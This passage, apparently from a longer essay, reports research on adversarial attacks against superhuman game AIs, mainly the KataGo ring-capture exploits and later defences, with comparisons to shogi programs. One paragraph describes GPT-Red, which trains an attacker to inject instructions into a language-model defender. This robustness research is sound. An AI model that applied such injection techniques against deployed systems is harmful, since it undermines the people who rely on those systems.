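They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It found a different weakness, leading KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

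More search helped KataGo, but slowly. Against the original version, without the passing rule, the adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Yet the adversary played ordinary Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody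 had exploited these weaknesses before.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary then won almost no games. After further training, it won 47% of games against the improved program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. It again won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up by studying three defences. They tested later KataGo versions that had trained on more of these positions. They also put a program through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender trained against it. Finally, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's usual type.

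| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training on example positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on example positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

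The attacker in the top row used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rules then stopped it from recapturing. The other attackers all captured rings. The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker reached an 81% win rate with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, but won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attackers it had already faced, but its resistance did not carry over to new versions of what a human would consider much the same trick.

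People found AWAKE's fault by playing, while the Go attackers needed long training runs and repeated access to KataGo's network. AWAKE's trap was a particular drop in the opening, and nothing suggests that other shogi programs shared it. The ring attack, with some adjustment by human players, worked against several Go programs. One resigned game is also much weaker evidence than thousands of completed ones. Despite these differences, the Go results answer the doubt about AWAKE's age, because they show that a program can be far stronger than any human and still lose repeatedly to a player who knows which position to aim for.

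### Later evidence

Newer work on other systems has had mixed results. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simple retraining did not protect game-playing agents well. A more elaborate defence, tested in the video game StarCraft II, failed when the researchers retrained the attackers and changed how many there were. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computation to find faults. It searches directly for situations in which a strong agent fails, without training an attacker. Searches that need less computation would help developers a good deal, since in the nine-round Go experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

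The most hopeful result concerns language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, with the attacker trying to slip in instructions that the defender should ignore. As the attacker moved on to new methods, the defender became steadily better at resisting attacks held back from training. Attackers trained on their own did well mainly against the defender they had practised on, which was also true of Akutsu's plan. But raising average resistance is easier than withstanding every new attacker, which the Go defences failed to do.

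Go players still take the weakness seriously. Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles and lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in August 2026 that people could now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", with messy moves that drag the program along. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this then, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Nobody tested the method on the AlphaGo he faced, so his claim about that match is a guess. Shin's match a month earlier shows how strong KataGo otherwise is. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He still had to recover to win the series 2–1, taking the last game by 11.5 points, as Kang reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수* (2026).

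Shogi programs are also far stronger now than AWAKE was. After Ponanza beat the reigning Meijin in 2017, Kimura said professionals had to accept that programs had overtaken them, and he expected nobody to challenge one again. By 2024 the leading programs were using NNUE or larger neural networks, and professionals watching that year's championship judged the best programs stronger than the top human players. Takizawa nevertheless cautioned in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)* that NNUE is not perfect. Without matches like FINAL, professionals have much less reason to spend months looking for its weaknesses.

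Developers of other programs may now have more reason to look for such weaknesses. Hisui, a first-time entrant, won the May 2026 championship on a tie-break in a field of 55. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the side moving first scored 83.9% in the final league, which corresponds to 23.5 points from 28 games if draws count as half. By the same method, the side moving first scored about 57% in the finals of the five championships up to 2024. One league is a small sample, but if the first move has become that valuable, a program moving second has very little room for mistakes in the opening.
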